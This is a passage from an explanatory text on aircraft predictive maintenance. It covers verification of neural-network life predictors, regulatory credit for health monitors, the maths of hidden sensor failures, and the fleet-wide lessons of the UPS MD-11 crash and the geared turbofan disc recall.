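- **If-then:** when the inputs lie in certain ranges, the predicted life lies in an expected range.

Seven tools solved all 62 problems in the Collins set. They proved the property in 45 cases and found a counterexample in the other 17. Those 17 are failures of the networks, because in each case a permitted input makes the prediction break the rule. How much these failures matter depends on whether a real bearing could produce such readings, and a 40% change in 16 readings may never happen in service.

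Verification is much harder for larger networks. The best tool in the same competition solved 63% of a set of 60 image-recognition problems, which were chosen partly for their difficulty. The tools can also contain errors, and the organisers do not yet require them to produce proofs that another program can check. Seven tools agreed on the Collins networks, so an error there is unlikely.

A proof of local robustness covers only the neighbourhood of one input. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, wanted properties that hold for all inputs, but checked the neighbourhoods of points in their test data to make the task manageable. They left for future work how well those points represent other inputs. *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* (2023) goes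 somewhat further by checking 100 consecutive time steps and reporting the share at which the prediction is robust. Both approaches could miss a kind of damage absent from the test data.

Robustness also does not imply accuracy. A network that predicted 100 flights for every bearing would be perfectly robust, and its prediction would never lengthen as the readings worsened, but it would be useless. Robustness can conflict with accuracy, because a 40% rise in vibration may be noise from a loose sensor or a real sign of damage. Engineers have to decide which changes the network should ignore before they can use a tool to prove that it ignores them.

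### A model that engineers can read

Henry and colleagues chose a model that engineers can inspect rule by rule. It estimates the health of each engine module from the average cruise readings of 13 sensors. It then uses these estimates to calculate the damage to each module, then to each of the engine's two shafts, and finally the remaining life. Under one rule, the high-pressure compressor has lost about 0.2% of its efficiency if the air leaving it is hot and the pressure is low at one other point and medium at another. The rules are "fuzzy", meaning that a temperature can be partly medium and partly high, so the prediction changes smoothly.

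The model has 333 adjustable parameters, compared with 10,631 to 4 million in the earlier networks listed for comparison. The health estimates were trained first and then frozen, so that training on remaining life could not change what "compressor damage" means. This constraint raised the average error on engines with several faults from 6.8 to 8.1 flights. That small loss of accuracy is acceptable if a workshop can use the result to identify which module to open.

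The model is weakest on fan faults. When Henry and colleagues left isolated fan faults out of the training data and tested the model on them, the error rose to 19.6 flights, and the predictions tended to be late. This is probably because the engine's control system holds the fan speed steady in cruise, so the fault appears only in fuel flow and temperatures that other faults also affect. Henry and colleagues argue that engineers can at least see that the model has failed, because the damage estimate rises part of the way and then levels off. The failure is clear on a graph next to the true remaining life, but a planner without the true value would see what looks like a moderately worn engine.

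A simple structure also makes proofs easier. By design, the predicted life can never exceed its cap or increase when estimated damage rises. Henry and colleagues have not yet run a verification tool to confirm this. The guarantees depend on the model's damage estimate, so they give no protection against a fan fault the model fails to detect.

### Deciding when to replace a part

A planner who has predicted how long a part will last must decide whether to replace it now or wait. Koutas and Straub (2026), in *Leaf It to Renewal*, start from the long-run cost per flight, which is the total cost of many successive parts divided by the total number of flights they provide. They note that some earlier studies instead averaged each part's own cost per flight, which gives a different answer. If two $200,000 parts last 1,000 and 4,000 flights, the airline pays $400,000 for 5,000 flights, or $80 per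 flight. Averaging the two parts' rates, $200 and $50, gives $125.

At each planning date, their method compares the cost of replacing the part now with the expected cost of waiting until the next date. As a simplified example, suppose a planned replacement costs $200,000, a failure in service costs $1 million, and the long-run cost is $50 per flight. Waiting another 10 flights saves about $500 but risks an extra $800,000, so the airline should replace the part once its chance of failing in those 10 flights exceeds 500/800,000, or about 1 in 1,600. If a failure cost only $20,000 more than a planned replacement, the threshold would be 1 in 40.

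This rule depends on the small chance of an early failure, not on the expected remaining life. Published test results provide very little information about that chance. A model with an average error of 10 flights can still badly misestimate a risk of 1 in 1,600, and a test on 100 engines could not reveal the mistake. A planner who has to rely on such a small probability should allow a generous margin.

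An airline can order a spare on weaker evidence than it needs to replace the part. If keeping the spare in stock costs $50 a day and an aircraft waiting for it costs $5,000 a day, the airline should order when the chance that the old part fails before delivery reaches 50/5,050, or about 1%. It can then keep the old part in service while it waits for better evidence.

Koutas and Straub tested their rules on simulated predictions and on C-MAPSS. The rules performed about as well as ones tuned to the data, and they were less likely to go wrong when few histories were available. But the method assumes that every failure is immediately obvious and that parts fail independently, so it is unsuitable for hidden failures and would underestimate the risk from a defect shared by both engines of an aircraft. Cost also cannot be the only consideration when a failure could kill people. Airlines have to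 follow mandatory life limits and inspections, whatever the model predicts.

Sometimes the best response to an uncertain prediction is to inspect the part. Suppose an engine's readings have a 90% chance of coming from a harmless sensor fault, with 4,000 flights left, and a 10% chance of coming from a damaged bearing, with 30 flights left. The expected remaining life is about 3,600 flights, which is wrong in either case. If a $2,000 check can tell which case is true, inspecting ten such engines costs $20,000 and should find about one damaged bearing, while the other engines stay in service.

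## When a monitor may replace an inspection

An airline saves more when a reliable monitor lets it do fewer inspections than when an uncertain prediction leads it to add one. It needs maintenance credit to do fewer, which is a regulator's permission to let a monitoring system replace or reduce an inspection that the rules would otherwise require.

### Advice and credit

Most alerts that airlines use today are only advice. An airline that sees an engine running hot may inspect it early, but it still carries out every scheduled inspection. If the monitor misses a failing part, the next inspection can find it. Once the airline has credit to use the monitor in place of that inspection, the inspection may no longer take place, so a missed fault is much more dangerous.

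Under the FAA's *Operational Authorization of Integrated Aircraft Health Management Systems* (AC 43-218, 2022, edited December 2025), a monitoring system needs design approval for credit if it "adds to, replaces, or intervenes in" accepted maintenance practices. An airline also needs authorisation to decide from monitoring data alone that a system is fit to fly. The airline needs no authorisation for tasks that it sets itself and that do not affect airworthiness.

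An airline may also act before a part reaches its certified limit. If the approved alert for a brake comes when 2% of its permitted wear remains, the airline can remove the brake at 5% to avoid a more expensive repair. The brake is not faulty at 5%, so removing it then is a business decision.

According to Rajamani, most existing monitoring functions entered service because they saved money and had no effect on safety, so their makers could introduce them without much regard to regulation. Anyone who wants to replace a required inspection with a monitor cannot introduce it that way.

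### From every 100 hours to every 500

In Rajamani's example of credit, mechanics inspect an engine's magnetic chip detectors every 100 flight hours. The manufacturer then adds a sensor in the oil line that continuously estimates how much metal is flowing past and issues an alert above a set amount. Because of the sensor, the manufacturer determines that mechanics can inspect the detectors every 500 hours instead.

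Mechanics now do one inspection every 500 flight hours instead of five, and Rajamani values the credit at 400 flight hours' worth of inspections. An engine that flies 3,000 hours a year would need 6 inspections instead of 30. The airline can compare the labour saved with the cost of fitting the sensor. If a new engine comes with the sensor, there is no earlier schedule to compare it with, and Rajamani calls the benefit "airworthiness credit" instead.

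The saving is easy to calculate, but it is harder to determine whether 500 hours is safe. According to *Certifiable Condition-Based Maintenance in Civil Aviation*, a German Aerospace Center (DLR) review by Meissner, Wicke and Wende, the basic test is whether a monitor detects damage at least as well as the task it replaces.

Suppose a failing bearing sheds detectable metal for 300 hours before it fails, and each inspection has an independent 90% chance of finding it. If inspections are 100 hours apart, three fall within those 300 hours, and all three miss the damage in 0.1% of cases. If they are 500 hours apart, 40% of failing bearings get no inspection in time and the rest get only one, so inspections miss 46% of failing bearings. A monitoring sensor could then miss only about 1 failing bearing in 460 (0.2%) if the combined miss rate is to return to 0.1%.

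This target depends heavily on how well the old inspections worked. If the chip detectors can never catch the metal from 5% of failing bearings, the old schedule missed about 5% however often mechanics checked. A sensor that misses 11% would then match it, provided the sensor can find the metal that the detectors cannot. An airline or regulator that overrates the existing inspection holds the monitor to an unreasonably high standard. The error can be large, since the Super Puma's chip detectors caught only 12% of the metal its planet gears shed. But the sensor would also miss a crack that sheds no metal.

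### The third level of MSG-3

In level 3 of MSG-3, analysts decide whether to make such a change. They first go through levels 1 and 2 as if there were no monitor and choose a conventional inspection, which the industry calls the "classic" task. They then consider whether a monitor could serve the same purpose. The monitor may replace the classic task completely or form a "hybrid" with a reduced version of it, as in the oil example.

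Level 3 grew out of three issue papers. Paper 180 (2018) proposed bringing health monitoring into MSG-3. Paper 197 (2021) clarified which features of a monitoring system need approval from certification staff, and Paper 211 (2023) covered how to determine whether the monitor is effective.

National regulators coordinate changes to MSG-3 through the International Maintenance Review Board Policy Board (IMRBPB). In June 2022 they voted on adopting paper 180 (minutes in IMRBPB, 2022), which became part of the 2023 edition. The paper covers an aircraft's systems but not its structure. The helicopter industry's working group did not support the effort at the time (minutes in IMRBPB, 2024), although helicopters were early users of health monitoring.

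By 2025, seven years after the first issue paper, manufacturers had little evidence from service to offer regulators. In May 2024, EASA's representative called the state of applications "very vague". A year later, Boeing reported that it had approved maintenance review board reports that included health monitoring, but thought it too early to assess how well the monitoring worked. Airbus expected its first applications by the end of 2025 and still considered this a trial phase (both statements are in IMRBPB (2025)).

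### Nine questions for the designer

Level 3 always starts from a classic task, which is awkward for a new engine designed around a sensor. Rajamani gives this as one reason for ARP7122, a recommended practice that the engineering standards body SAE published in May 2025. ARP7122 applies to the entire aircraft and covers the whole chain from the sensor to the computers on the ground. In April 2026, SAE cancelled its earlier guidance for engines alone, *A Process for Utilizing Aerospace Propulsion Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit*.

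ARP7122 sets out the design work as a checklist of nine questions. Question 1 covers the justification for using a monitor. Questions 2 to 7 cover its design, including the criteria for success and the measures that keep the aircraft safe if the monitor fails. Questions 8 and 9 cover documentation, maintenance of the monitor and continued checks that it works in service. For the oil sensor, a designer would have to explain why the engine needs it, decide what share of failing bearings it must detect, and plan for its failure.

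In two of the document's worked examples from industry, Delta Air Lines' maintenance division used sensors to monitor structure on Boeing 737s. One example covers the rear pressure bulkhead, and the other covers the area where technicians had installed Wi-Fi antennas.

A completed checklist does not guarantee approval. SAE prescribes no assurance levels and leaves the applicant and the regulator to decide how much evidence and mitigation are enough. An SAE document also cannot change a maintenance programme by itself. EASA's representative told the 2022 meeting that the regulators' board would first have to agree to a change in MSG-3.

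### What the FAA expects of an airline

Credit in the United States requires two approvals. The manufacturer, or a company that modifies the aircraft, first gets the FAA to certify the monitoring system for credit. Each airline then needs authorisation to use it and must notify the FAA at least 90 days beforehand. The circular is not legally binding, so an airline may propose another way to meet the underlying regulations.

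The required rigour depends on what would happen if the monitored system failed. A monitor for an engine bearing needs better assurance than one for a coffee maker, even if they run on the same computer. The severity of a failure also affects how often the sensor takes readings, how much data may go missing and how securely the airline has to handle the data. If the monitor fulfils a legal requirement, such as a mandatory airworthiness limitation or engine monitoring for long flights far from an airport, the FAA treats the related system as critical by default.

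Most ground equipment consists of ordinary commercial computers and software not developed to aviation standards, but the FAA still wants their accuracy and integrity to be equivalent to those of the rest of the chain. Earlier FAA guidance for helicopters, which Rajamani summarises, suggested methods such as processing the data on dissimilar hardware and developing software independently. If two different computers disagree about the metal in the oil, someone can investigate before the aircraft flies, though comparing them won't reveal a faulty input that they share.

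Airlines also need a plan for missing data. The FAA wants them to identify data loss as early as possible and to issue an alert if part of the chain from aircraft to analyst is missing. On G-REDL, a badly closed data card kept chip warnings from producing an alert. With a report of the incomplete download, engineers would at least have known that they were not seeing all the data.

If the data do not arrive, mechanics may have to return to the classic manual inspection. An aircraft that stores its readings on board can sometimes supply the missing data later. The airline still has to keep the tools, instructions and trained people for an inspection it seldom performs, a cost that is easy to overlook.

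After approval, the FAA wants operators to report when a monitor misses a fault it was certified to find, and when it detects one that a workshop cannot confirm. This guidance is for operators without a formal surveillance programme; airlines that have one are supposed to connect the monitor to it. Reports of missed faults show whether the monitor's credit is still justified. Unconfirmed detections may reveal a bad sensor, a limit set too low or a fault that appears only in flight. The North Sea trial, in which Bristow received no workshop findings on its rejected gearboxes, lacked such reports.

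Some airlines will have monitored and unmonitored aircraft of the same type. If mechanics move a part from a monitored aircraft to an unmonitored one, the part's inspection schedule may depend on a sensor that the new aircraft lacks. The FAA therefore suggests tracking such parts or keeping them separate.

No monitor may replace a "required inspection item". These are checks of work, such as reconnecting a flight control, that could endanger the aircraft if done badly or with the wrong part. Someone other than the mechanic who did the work has to inspect it. A vibration sensor might detect a badly fitted part, but only once the aircraft was running, and perhaps not before take-off. People also remain responsible for decisions based on monitoring data, and anyone who uses the data to declare an aircraft fit to fly needs the appropriate mechanic's or repairman's certificate.

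### Who checks the monitor

At the regulators' 2025 meeting, an official from the United Arab Emirates described health monitoring as "a scheduled task with a continuous interval". The oil sensor checks the bearing continuously, but only while the sensor works. If it can no longer detect metal, it sends no alert, just as when the bearing is healthy. This is a hidden failure, one that nobody notices in normal operation.

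If a device has a constant hazard rate λ and mechanics test it every T hours, the share of time it spends out of action is approximately:

unavailability ≈ λT/2

Suppose a sensor fails on average once per 100,000 hours and mechanics test it every 1,000 hours. It has about a 1% chance of failing between two tests. The failure is about equally likely at any point in that interval, so on average the sensor stays broken for half the interval before a test reveals it. It is therefore unavailable about half of 1%, or 0.5%, of the time.

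On that schedule, the oil sensor would miss more than the 0.2% of failing bearings allowed in the first calculation, even if it never missed any metal while working. A test every 200 hours would cut its unavailability to 0.1%, but might take more labour than the credit saves. An automatic self-test is usually better.

The formula is accurate only when a failure between tests is unlikely. If nobody tests the sensor for 20,000 hours, the formula gives 10%, while the exact figure is 9.4%. The formula also gives an average, so the risk is higher late in the interval. Just before a test at 1,000 hours, the chance that the sensor has failed is 1%, twice the average.

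A more serious assumption is that every test finds the fault and leaves the sensor working. If mechanics forget to reconnect the sensor after 1 test in 200, its unavailability rises by about 0.5 percentage points, and testing more often will not reduce that increase.

The aircraft is in danger when the bearing fails while the sensor is not working. If a bearing starts to fail once per million hours and the sensor is unavailable 0.5% of the time, this happens about once in 200 million hours. This calculation assumes that the two failures are independent. A common-cause failure, such as overheated oil damaging both the bearing and the sensor, could make the combination far more frequent.

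The remaining 500-hour inspection only partially tests the sensor. If a mechanic finds metal that the sensor did not report, the sensor is probably faulty. But the chip detector is usually clean, and a clean detector doesn't show whether the sensor works. A proper test has to give the sensor something to detect, such as an artificial signal. A self-test may immediately find a broken wire but miss a sensor that has drifted and now underestimates the metal. Meissner and colleagues therefore want the monitoring system to have its own scheduled maintenance, including inspections to confirm that the sensors perform properly.

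### Rules for learned monitors

At the 2024 meeting of regulators and industry, the chair of the manufacturers' and airlines' group asked how far they could rely on AI to replace classic maintenance tasks. Engineers usually assure aircraft software by tracing each piece of code to a written requirement and testing whether the code meets it. They cannot do this for a neural network, because its behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers set by training.

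EASA's alternative is "learning assurance", in which a developer defines the conditions the network will operate in and shows that the training and test data represent them. The developer then measures how well the network performs on new data and checks that it still behaves as intended once installed on its final hardware. For a bearing monitor, the data might have to cover hot and cold climates, short and long flights, and bearings from each supplier. A developer could easily overlook differences between suppliers, yet both planet gears that broke on the Super Pumas had bearings from the same supplier.

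The amount of evidence needed depends partly on how much the system does without a person. EASA distinguishes systems that assist people (level 1), systems that work with people as a team (level 2), and more autonomous systems (level 3). These levels are unrelated to the levels of MSG-3. A network that estimates a bearing's remaining life and leaves the decision to an engineer would normally be level 1.

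In November 2025, EASA turned this approach into a formal proposal on AI trustworthiness, covering levels 1 and 2. The proposal set out a general framework, and EASA planned to build it into the rules for particular fields, such as aircraft design and maintenance, in a second step. A maintenance company therefore could not use the proposal alone to get credit for a learned monitor.

SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE have worked on a standard for developing learned components, numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The committees chose to begin with models whose training ends before they enter service. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance similarly distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed in use, from "learning" systems, which keep changing. The FAA wants to start with low-risk uses and apply the experience to more demanding ones. The roadmap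 is a plan for developing methods and does not offer a route to approval.

A fixed network is easier to assess, but an airline will want to retrain it when new types of failure occur. The retrained network could detect a new type but miss one that the earlier version caught, so the developer would have to repeat many of the tests. This makes frequent updates expensive, even when each one improves the average prediction.

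Regulators also lack an agreed standard for how well a monitor must perform. Meissner and colleagues find extensive rules for monitoring hardware but no adequate guidelines for measuring or setting the minimum performance of a diagnosis or prediction. The lack of guidelines affects conventional monitors as well as those that use machine learning. Researchers report average errors on simulated engines, but these can't serve as the standard because they reveal little about rare, dangerous misses.

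Until such rules mature, designers can limit how much depends on the network. The oil sensor could keep a fixed limit that triggers an alert whatever the network predicts, and the 500-hour inspection could serve as a further check. A runtime monitor could also warn when the readings differ too much from the training data. The airline would get less credit than if it relied on the network alone, but would need much less evidence about the network.

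### Why credit is still rare

Many people in the industry think credit is too hard to get. Meissner and colleagues quote the complaint that regulators, operators and manufacturers "still do not recognize certified credit for health management solutions". Rajamani also calls certification a barrier, although he thinks the recent guidance makes it harder to argue that regulators oppose these systems.

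Teubert, Pohya and Gorospe (2023) investigated the problem for NASA and DLR in *An Analysis of Barriers Preventing the Widespread Adoption of Predictive and Prescriptive Maintenance*. They reviewed the literature and spoke to 24 experts from industry, universities and government. They identified five barriers:

- the difficulty of predicting how complex systems degrade;
- validation, safety assurance and regulation;
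- the cost of adoption;
- the difficulty of estimating the benefits;
- the availability, quality and ownership of data.

They found a shortage of standards and no fully clear regulatory route to widespread approval. They consider machine learning algorithms especially hard to validate. Kai Goebel, an expert at the research company PARC, told them that prediction models often work well in the laboratory and poorly in operation, which gives regulators good reason to hesitate. The barriers reinforce one another, since poor data make validation harder and expensive validation weakens the business case.

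Jet engines are an exception, which suggests that regulation is not the whole explanation. Engine manufacturers have invested heavily in prediction, and Teubert and colleagues attribute this to contracts under which the manufacturer maintains the engine for a fixed price per flight hour. The manufacturer then keeps the money it saves by avoiding unnecessary work. For many other parts, the company that could build the monitor does not pay for the maintenance, and easier approval would not change that.

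Airlines may also save less than enthusiasts suggest. Teubert and colleagues cite a US Department of Energy estimate that predictive maintenance can cut maintenance costs by 30%, but that figure does not come from aviation. They also cite an estimate from the aviation consultancy ICF that airlines could save up to $3 billion, about 3% of the $94 billion that airlines spent on maintenance in 2023. The ICF estimate is probably the better guide for airlines.

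Regulators have good reasons for caution, mainly that dangerous failures are rare. In the oil example, the sensor would be allowed to miss at most 1 failing bearing in 460. To show this with 95% confidence, the sensor would have to detect about 1,400 failing bearings without a miss. No airline could wait for that many, and a well-maintained fleet might never produce them. If the old inspections missed 5% of failing bearings, the sensor would be allowed to miss 11%, and 26 detections without a miss would be enough.

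Measuring how well people perform the existing inspection could therefore do more to make credit attainable than improving the sensor. Regulators may still want the higher standard, because an approval applies to every aircraft that uses the monitor, and one wrong assumption can weaken the protection of a whole fleet.

Manufacturers can get some of the evidence from tests in which engineers introduce damage or put metal into the oil. These tests can show whether the sensor detects a known amount of debris, but not whether a real bearing will shed that much before it fails. The assumption that it would proved wrong on LN-OJF.

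An airline can start to test that assumption by running the sensor for several years while mechanics continue to inspect every 100 hours. Each time either method finds metal, engineers can check whether the other found it too, and a workshop can examine the bearing. If the sensor performs well, the regulator could allow 200 hours between inspections, then 300, and withdraw the extension if the sensor is found to have missed faults. For the first few years, the airline would have to pay for both methods and the sensor would save no inspection work.

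## How one failure changes the care of a whole fleet

If a sensor misses a fault on one aircraft, it may miss the same fault on every other aircraft fitted with that type of sensor. Similarly, a part that breaks sooner than its designers expected may also break early on other aircraft. When a mechanic finds such a part, engineers have to decide whether the rest of the fleet needs attention. To decide well, they need good reports and an understanding of what the broken part could do to the aircraft.

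### From a broken part to a legal order

Suppose a mechanic finds a crack in a bracket that holds an engine. The airline asks the manufacturer how to repair it. For certain kinds of defect, the airline must also send the FAA a "service difficulty report". If the manufacturer thinks other aircraft could be at risk, its engineers review the case under a "continued operational safety" programme. An internal board then decides whether the defect is a safety issue.

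The manufacturer normally sends airlines a service letter for information, a service bulletin for a notable problem and an alert service bulletin for a potentially critical one. Airlines can decline to follow the advice in any of these, but they must comply with an airworthiness directive, a legal order from the FAA that applies to every aircraft of the type. For example, FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* bars all MD-11s from flying until their operators have inspected and corrected them by an approved method.

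Few safety reports lead to a directive. An FAA manager testified at a May 2026 hearing that Boeing submits about 4,000 reports to the agency each year. About half concern potential safety issues, and 50 to 100 lead to directives, or one for every 40 to 80 reports (Aviation Week, *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues*, 2026). Reviewers therefore spend most of their time on defects that never lead to a directive, and a dangerous case they misjudge can be one among thousands they judged correctly.

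### How an MD-11 lost its engine

The hearing concerned UPS Flight 2976. On 4 November 2025, the MD-11 freighter's left engine tore away from the wing as the pilots raised the nose for take-off from Louisville, Kentucky. The aircraft climbed about 30 feet and crashed into buildings beyond the runway. All three pilots and 12 people on the ground died.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has not published its final report. At the end of the hearing, it said it hoped to finish by May 2027 at the latest (NTSB, 2026). The account below comes from its interim reports, the testimony and the parties' submissions, so the official finding on the cause may differ in emphasis.

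An MD-11's wing engine hangs from a pylon, a structure bolted to the underside of the wing. At the back of the pylon, two metal lugs hold a spherical bearing, a ball inside a ring called a race. A bolt through the ball connects the pylon to the wing. The bearing helps spread the load evenly across the two lugs.

On Flight 2976, the race had split into two rings. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* reports that fatigue cracks started all the way around a groove on the race's inner surface and made up about 75% of the fracture. Damage to the race can change how the lugs share the load. Fatigue cracks grew in both lugs, and both broke on that take-off.

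Boeing had calculated that if one lug failed, the other would hold the engine. Having two lugs protects against a flaw in one, but a broken bearing can damage both.

### Twenty-three years of warnings

McDonnell Douglas developed the MD-11 from its DC-10. By 1980, seven DC-10 operators had found a total of eleven cracked bearings in the same position, and the company had warned that continuing to fly with a cracked bearing could damage the surrounding structure. The DC-10 bearing was a different part, but the joint was similar enough for the warning to be relevant to the MD-11. Boeing took over responsibility for both aircraft when it bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997.

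The first known MD-11 failure came in July 2002, after 8,515 flights. The bearing's race had broken in half and one lug had bent, leaving a gap of 0.8 mm between the tops of the lugs. Boeing advised the operator to replace the bearing immediately and the bulkhead, which includes the lugs, at the next heavy maintenance visit. The bent lug showed that a broken bearing could damage the parts that held the engine on. But investigators found no evidence that Boeing put the case through a safety review, and Boeing no longer has its analysis.

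In August 2007, FedEx reported a broken bearing race to the FAA. Boeing approved the repair, but may not have known that the old bearing had broken. A month later, a maintenance company working for another operator found a broken race and a cracked lug on an aircraft with only 6,058 flights. The crack was too deep to grind out, so Boeing recommended replacing the bulkhead.

This time Boeing's safety board did review the case. It concluded that the failure was "not a safety issue" because a calculation showed practically no crack growth in the lugs, the second lug would hold if the first one broke, and mechanics looked at the mount every 30 months.

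The fleet's records gave reason to question at least two of these. A deep crack after 6,058 flights was hard to reconcile with a calculation that showed practically no crack growth. Melanie Violette, an FAA technical adviser, testified that the information about an actual crack never reached the review process, and that if it had, the decision "might very well have been different".

For the 30-month figure, Boeing assumed that airlines would alternate general and detailed visual inspections, doing each one every 60 months. UPS did both every 72 months. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, mechanics last did both on the accident aircraft in October 2021, four years before the crash. On the schedule Boeing assumed, someone would have looked at the mount again in 2024.

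Boeing redesigned the bearing without the groove and recommended the new version in a service letter in May 2008. The letter covered one failure, left out the cracked lug and described existing inspections as sufficient. UPS decided it did not need to act. Within nine months Boeing had three more reports, including one from a UPS aircraft and one of another deformed lug. After a third damaged lug, Boeing should have reconsidered the 2007 decision, which rested on the claim that a broken bearing would not make the joint fail. Instead, it treated the UPS case as an extension of the earlier case.

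In February 2011 it sent a revised letter that listed four failures on three aircraft but again omitted the damage to the lugs. Airlines could still fit the old design as a replacement. UPS read the letter and again did not change its inspection programme.

### Ten failures in two sets of files

The NTSB eventually found ten earlier failures. Operators had reported seven to Boeing and four to the FAA, but only two to both. One, on a FedEx aircraft in December 2022, was reported to neither. Anyone at the FAA looking for a trend therefore had four cases spread over two decades.

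Ten may also be too low. Boeing knew of two of the FAA's four cases, which suggests that it knew of about half of all failures, for a total of about 14. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and checking what share of the next is marked. Four cases are a tiny sample, and the method assumes that reports to Boeing and to the FAA were independent. But UPS found broken races on three of its 26 aircraft after the crash, which is direct evidence that some failures had gone undiscovered.

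Even the existing reports were hard to combine. AVweb's *NTSB*, a news article on the first day of the hearing, describes testimony that inconsistent part names and codes made trends harder to find. Boeing's data scientists had the same trouble with mechanics' free-text entries.

### A later first inspection

One mandatory inspection might have found the damage. The MD-11's airworthiness limitations required a special detailed inspection of the lugs, using techniques that can reveal cracks too small to see, and the first was due at 19,900 flights. In 2014 Boeing applied to delay the first such inspections of 104 structural elements, including the lugs. Funk (2026) explains in *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew* that airlines wanted to combine more heavy maintenance in a single visit. The FAA agreed to delay the first lug inspection to 29,260 flights.

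Boeing supported the request with a fatigue calculation from the aircraft's certification. The calculation may well have been right for lugs with a sound bearing, but the service record showed that bearings did not stay sound for that long. In AVweb's *Guest Post*, the safety engineer Teresa Konopka lists five failures that occurred before the request, at 6,058 to 13,650 flights. The request was perhaps the clearest opportunity to correct the analysis, because it required both companies and the regulator to ask how long the joint would last. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, said at the hearing that seemingly no one had looked at the failures.

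The accident aircraft had made 21,043 flights. Under the original limit, mechanics would have inspected its lugs about 1,100 flights before the crash. They would probably have found the problem if the lugs had cracked by then, but investigators have not published an estimate of how fast the cracks grew. The original limit was also a poor safeguard against this defect, since all five failures on Konopka's list happened well before it.

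### What the parties say

UPS argues that it followed every required programme and relied on Boeing's judgement that the bearing was not a safety problem. Boeing had put a better inspection procedure in the maintenance manual, which tells mechanics how to do a job, but never added it to the maintenance planning document, which airlines use to schedule maintenance. UPS concluded that it had no new task. It also says that a race can break without visibly moving out of place, and that its records showed no movement on the accident aircraft.

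Boeing says it judged the 2007 failure on the information available at the time, recommended better inspections and left operators responsible for their own programmes, according to Fox Business' *UPS says Boeing guidance led carrier not to adopt enhanced MD-11 inspections* (2026). The maintenance company, STE San Antonio Aerospace, says UPS asked it to check for corrosion, not for signs of a failed bearing.

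UPS has the stronger argument about the letters, because an airline cannot consider lug damage it has not been told about. Its case on the bearing is weaker, since one of the bearing failures had happened on its own aircraft. Boeing's appeal to the information available at the time is hard to accept for the lugs, because the company had received the reports of a bent lug in 2002 and a cracked one in 2007.

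Boeing staff have since conceded that the bearing should have counted as a "principal structural element", a part whose failure could destroy the aircraft, according to STAT Times' *NTSB hearing reveals prior warnings before fatal UPS MD-11 crash* (2026). That article draws heavily on a law firm representing victims' families, but the concession matches the FAA's testimony that it had also misunderstood the danger.

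UPS retired its MD-11s. FedEx resumed flying in May 2026 with redesigned bearings that it must replace every 4,000 flights, about two-thirds of the bearing's age at the earliest known failure. Boeing and the FAA have in effect moved the bearing from on-condition maintenance to fixed-age replacement. That makes sense for a part hidden inside the joint that can break without visible signs.

### Contaminated powder in the geared turbofan

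Two failures were enough to change the care of the whole fleet of Pratt & Whitney geared turbofan engines, which power many Airbus A320neo airliners. The manufacturer makes some of the engine's discs by compacting and forging a fine nickel-alloy powder. A microscopic contaminant in the powder can leave a weak spot inside the disc, where a fatigue crack may start long before the disc reaches its life limit.

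The first warning came in March 2020, when a turbine disc in an older engine, the V2500, burst on a Vietnam Airlines A321 and threw debris through the engine's casing. The FAA later also ordered ultrasonic inspections of some geared turbofan discs, because they came from similar material. In December 2022, a compressor disc in a geared turbofan broke up during take-off, and the pilots stopped on the runway. Pratt & Whitney reviewed its production records and parts returned from service, and concluded that discs from certain production runs could fail much earlier than it had calculated.

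The company could act on this because manufacturers and airlines keep a history of every life-limited part. Each disc has a serial number. The manufacturer's records link that number to a batch of metal, and the airline's records link it to an engine and a count of flights. In July 2023 RTX, Pratt & Whitney's parent company, dated the suspect powder to between late 2015 and the third quarter of 2021. It announced that about 1,200 of more than 3,000 A320neo engines would need early removal.

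Inspecting the engines was much harder than finding them. Mechanics have to take each engine off the wing and dismantle it before technicians can send ultrasound through the disc at several angles to look for a flaw. In September 2023 RTX added 600 to 700 workshop visits to its plan through 2026 and expected each engine to be out of service for up to 300 days. It forecast that an average of 350 aircraft would be on the ground over those years. It estimated the total cost, including compensation to airlines, at $6 billion to $7 billion, of which Pratt & Whitney would pay about half and its partners the rest.

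Through 2025, RTX told investors that the programme remained on track, but airlines still faced disruption. Wizz Air had about 40 aircraft parked that spring.

The first analysis was wrong here too, and was corrected only after a second disc broke. The aircraft was still on the ground partly by luck. But everyone already knew that a bursting disc is dangerous, whereas the MD-11's bearing had entered service with the wrong classification. Serial numbers help engineers find the other suspect parts, but not decide whether to look for them.

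### What a clean record can prove

Before November 2025, no MD-11 had lost an engine because of a broken bearing. Such a record is evidence that the joint was safe, but only up to a limit that engineers can calculate.

Suppose a failure occurs at a constant rate of λ per flight hour. The chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). This falls to 5% when λn is about 3, so any rate above 3/n would have produced at least one failure with a probability of more than 95%. After n hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore:

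λ ≤ 3/n

Regulators commonly look for a rate of dangerous system failures on a large airliner below one per billion flight hours. The table shows how much failure-free flying is needed to demonstrate that rate and two less demanding ones, for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

| Failure rate to show | Hours without a failure | Time for the fleet to fly them |
|---|---|---|
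| 1 per 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 5 weeks |
| 1 per 10 million hours | 30 million | 10 years |
| 1 per billion hours | 3 billion | 1,000 years |

McDonnell Douglas built 200 MD-11s. If they had flown an average of 80,000 hours each, the fleet would have had 16 million hours without losing an engine this way. The bound would have been about one loss per 5 million hours, nearly 200 times the one-per-billion rate. The bound is still useful after one failure, but the 3 in the formula rises to 4.7.

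The formula also overstates the assurance that flight hours provide, because it assumes a constant failure rate, which is false for fatigue. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft with 10,000 hours each has flown 10 million hours, but those hours provide no direct evidence of what happens to an aircraft at 20,000 hours. The hours must also come from aircraft of the same design in the same kind of use.

### Resnikoff's paradox

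Waiting for more failures would make the estimate more precise, but that is unacceptable when the failures kill people. The mathematician Howard Resnikoff made this point in *Mathematical Aspects of Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (1978), a companion to Nowlan and Heap's report. The people who design a maintenance programme most need data on critical failures, but a programme that works prevents those failures, so they have to manage with little of that data.

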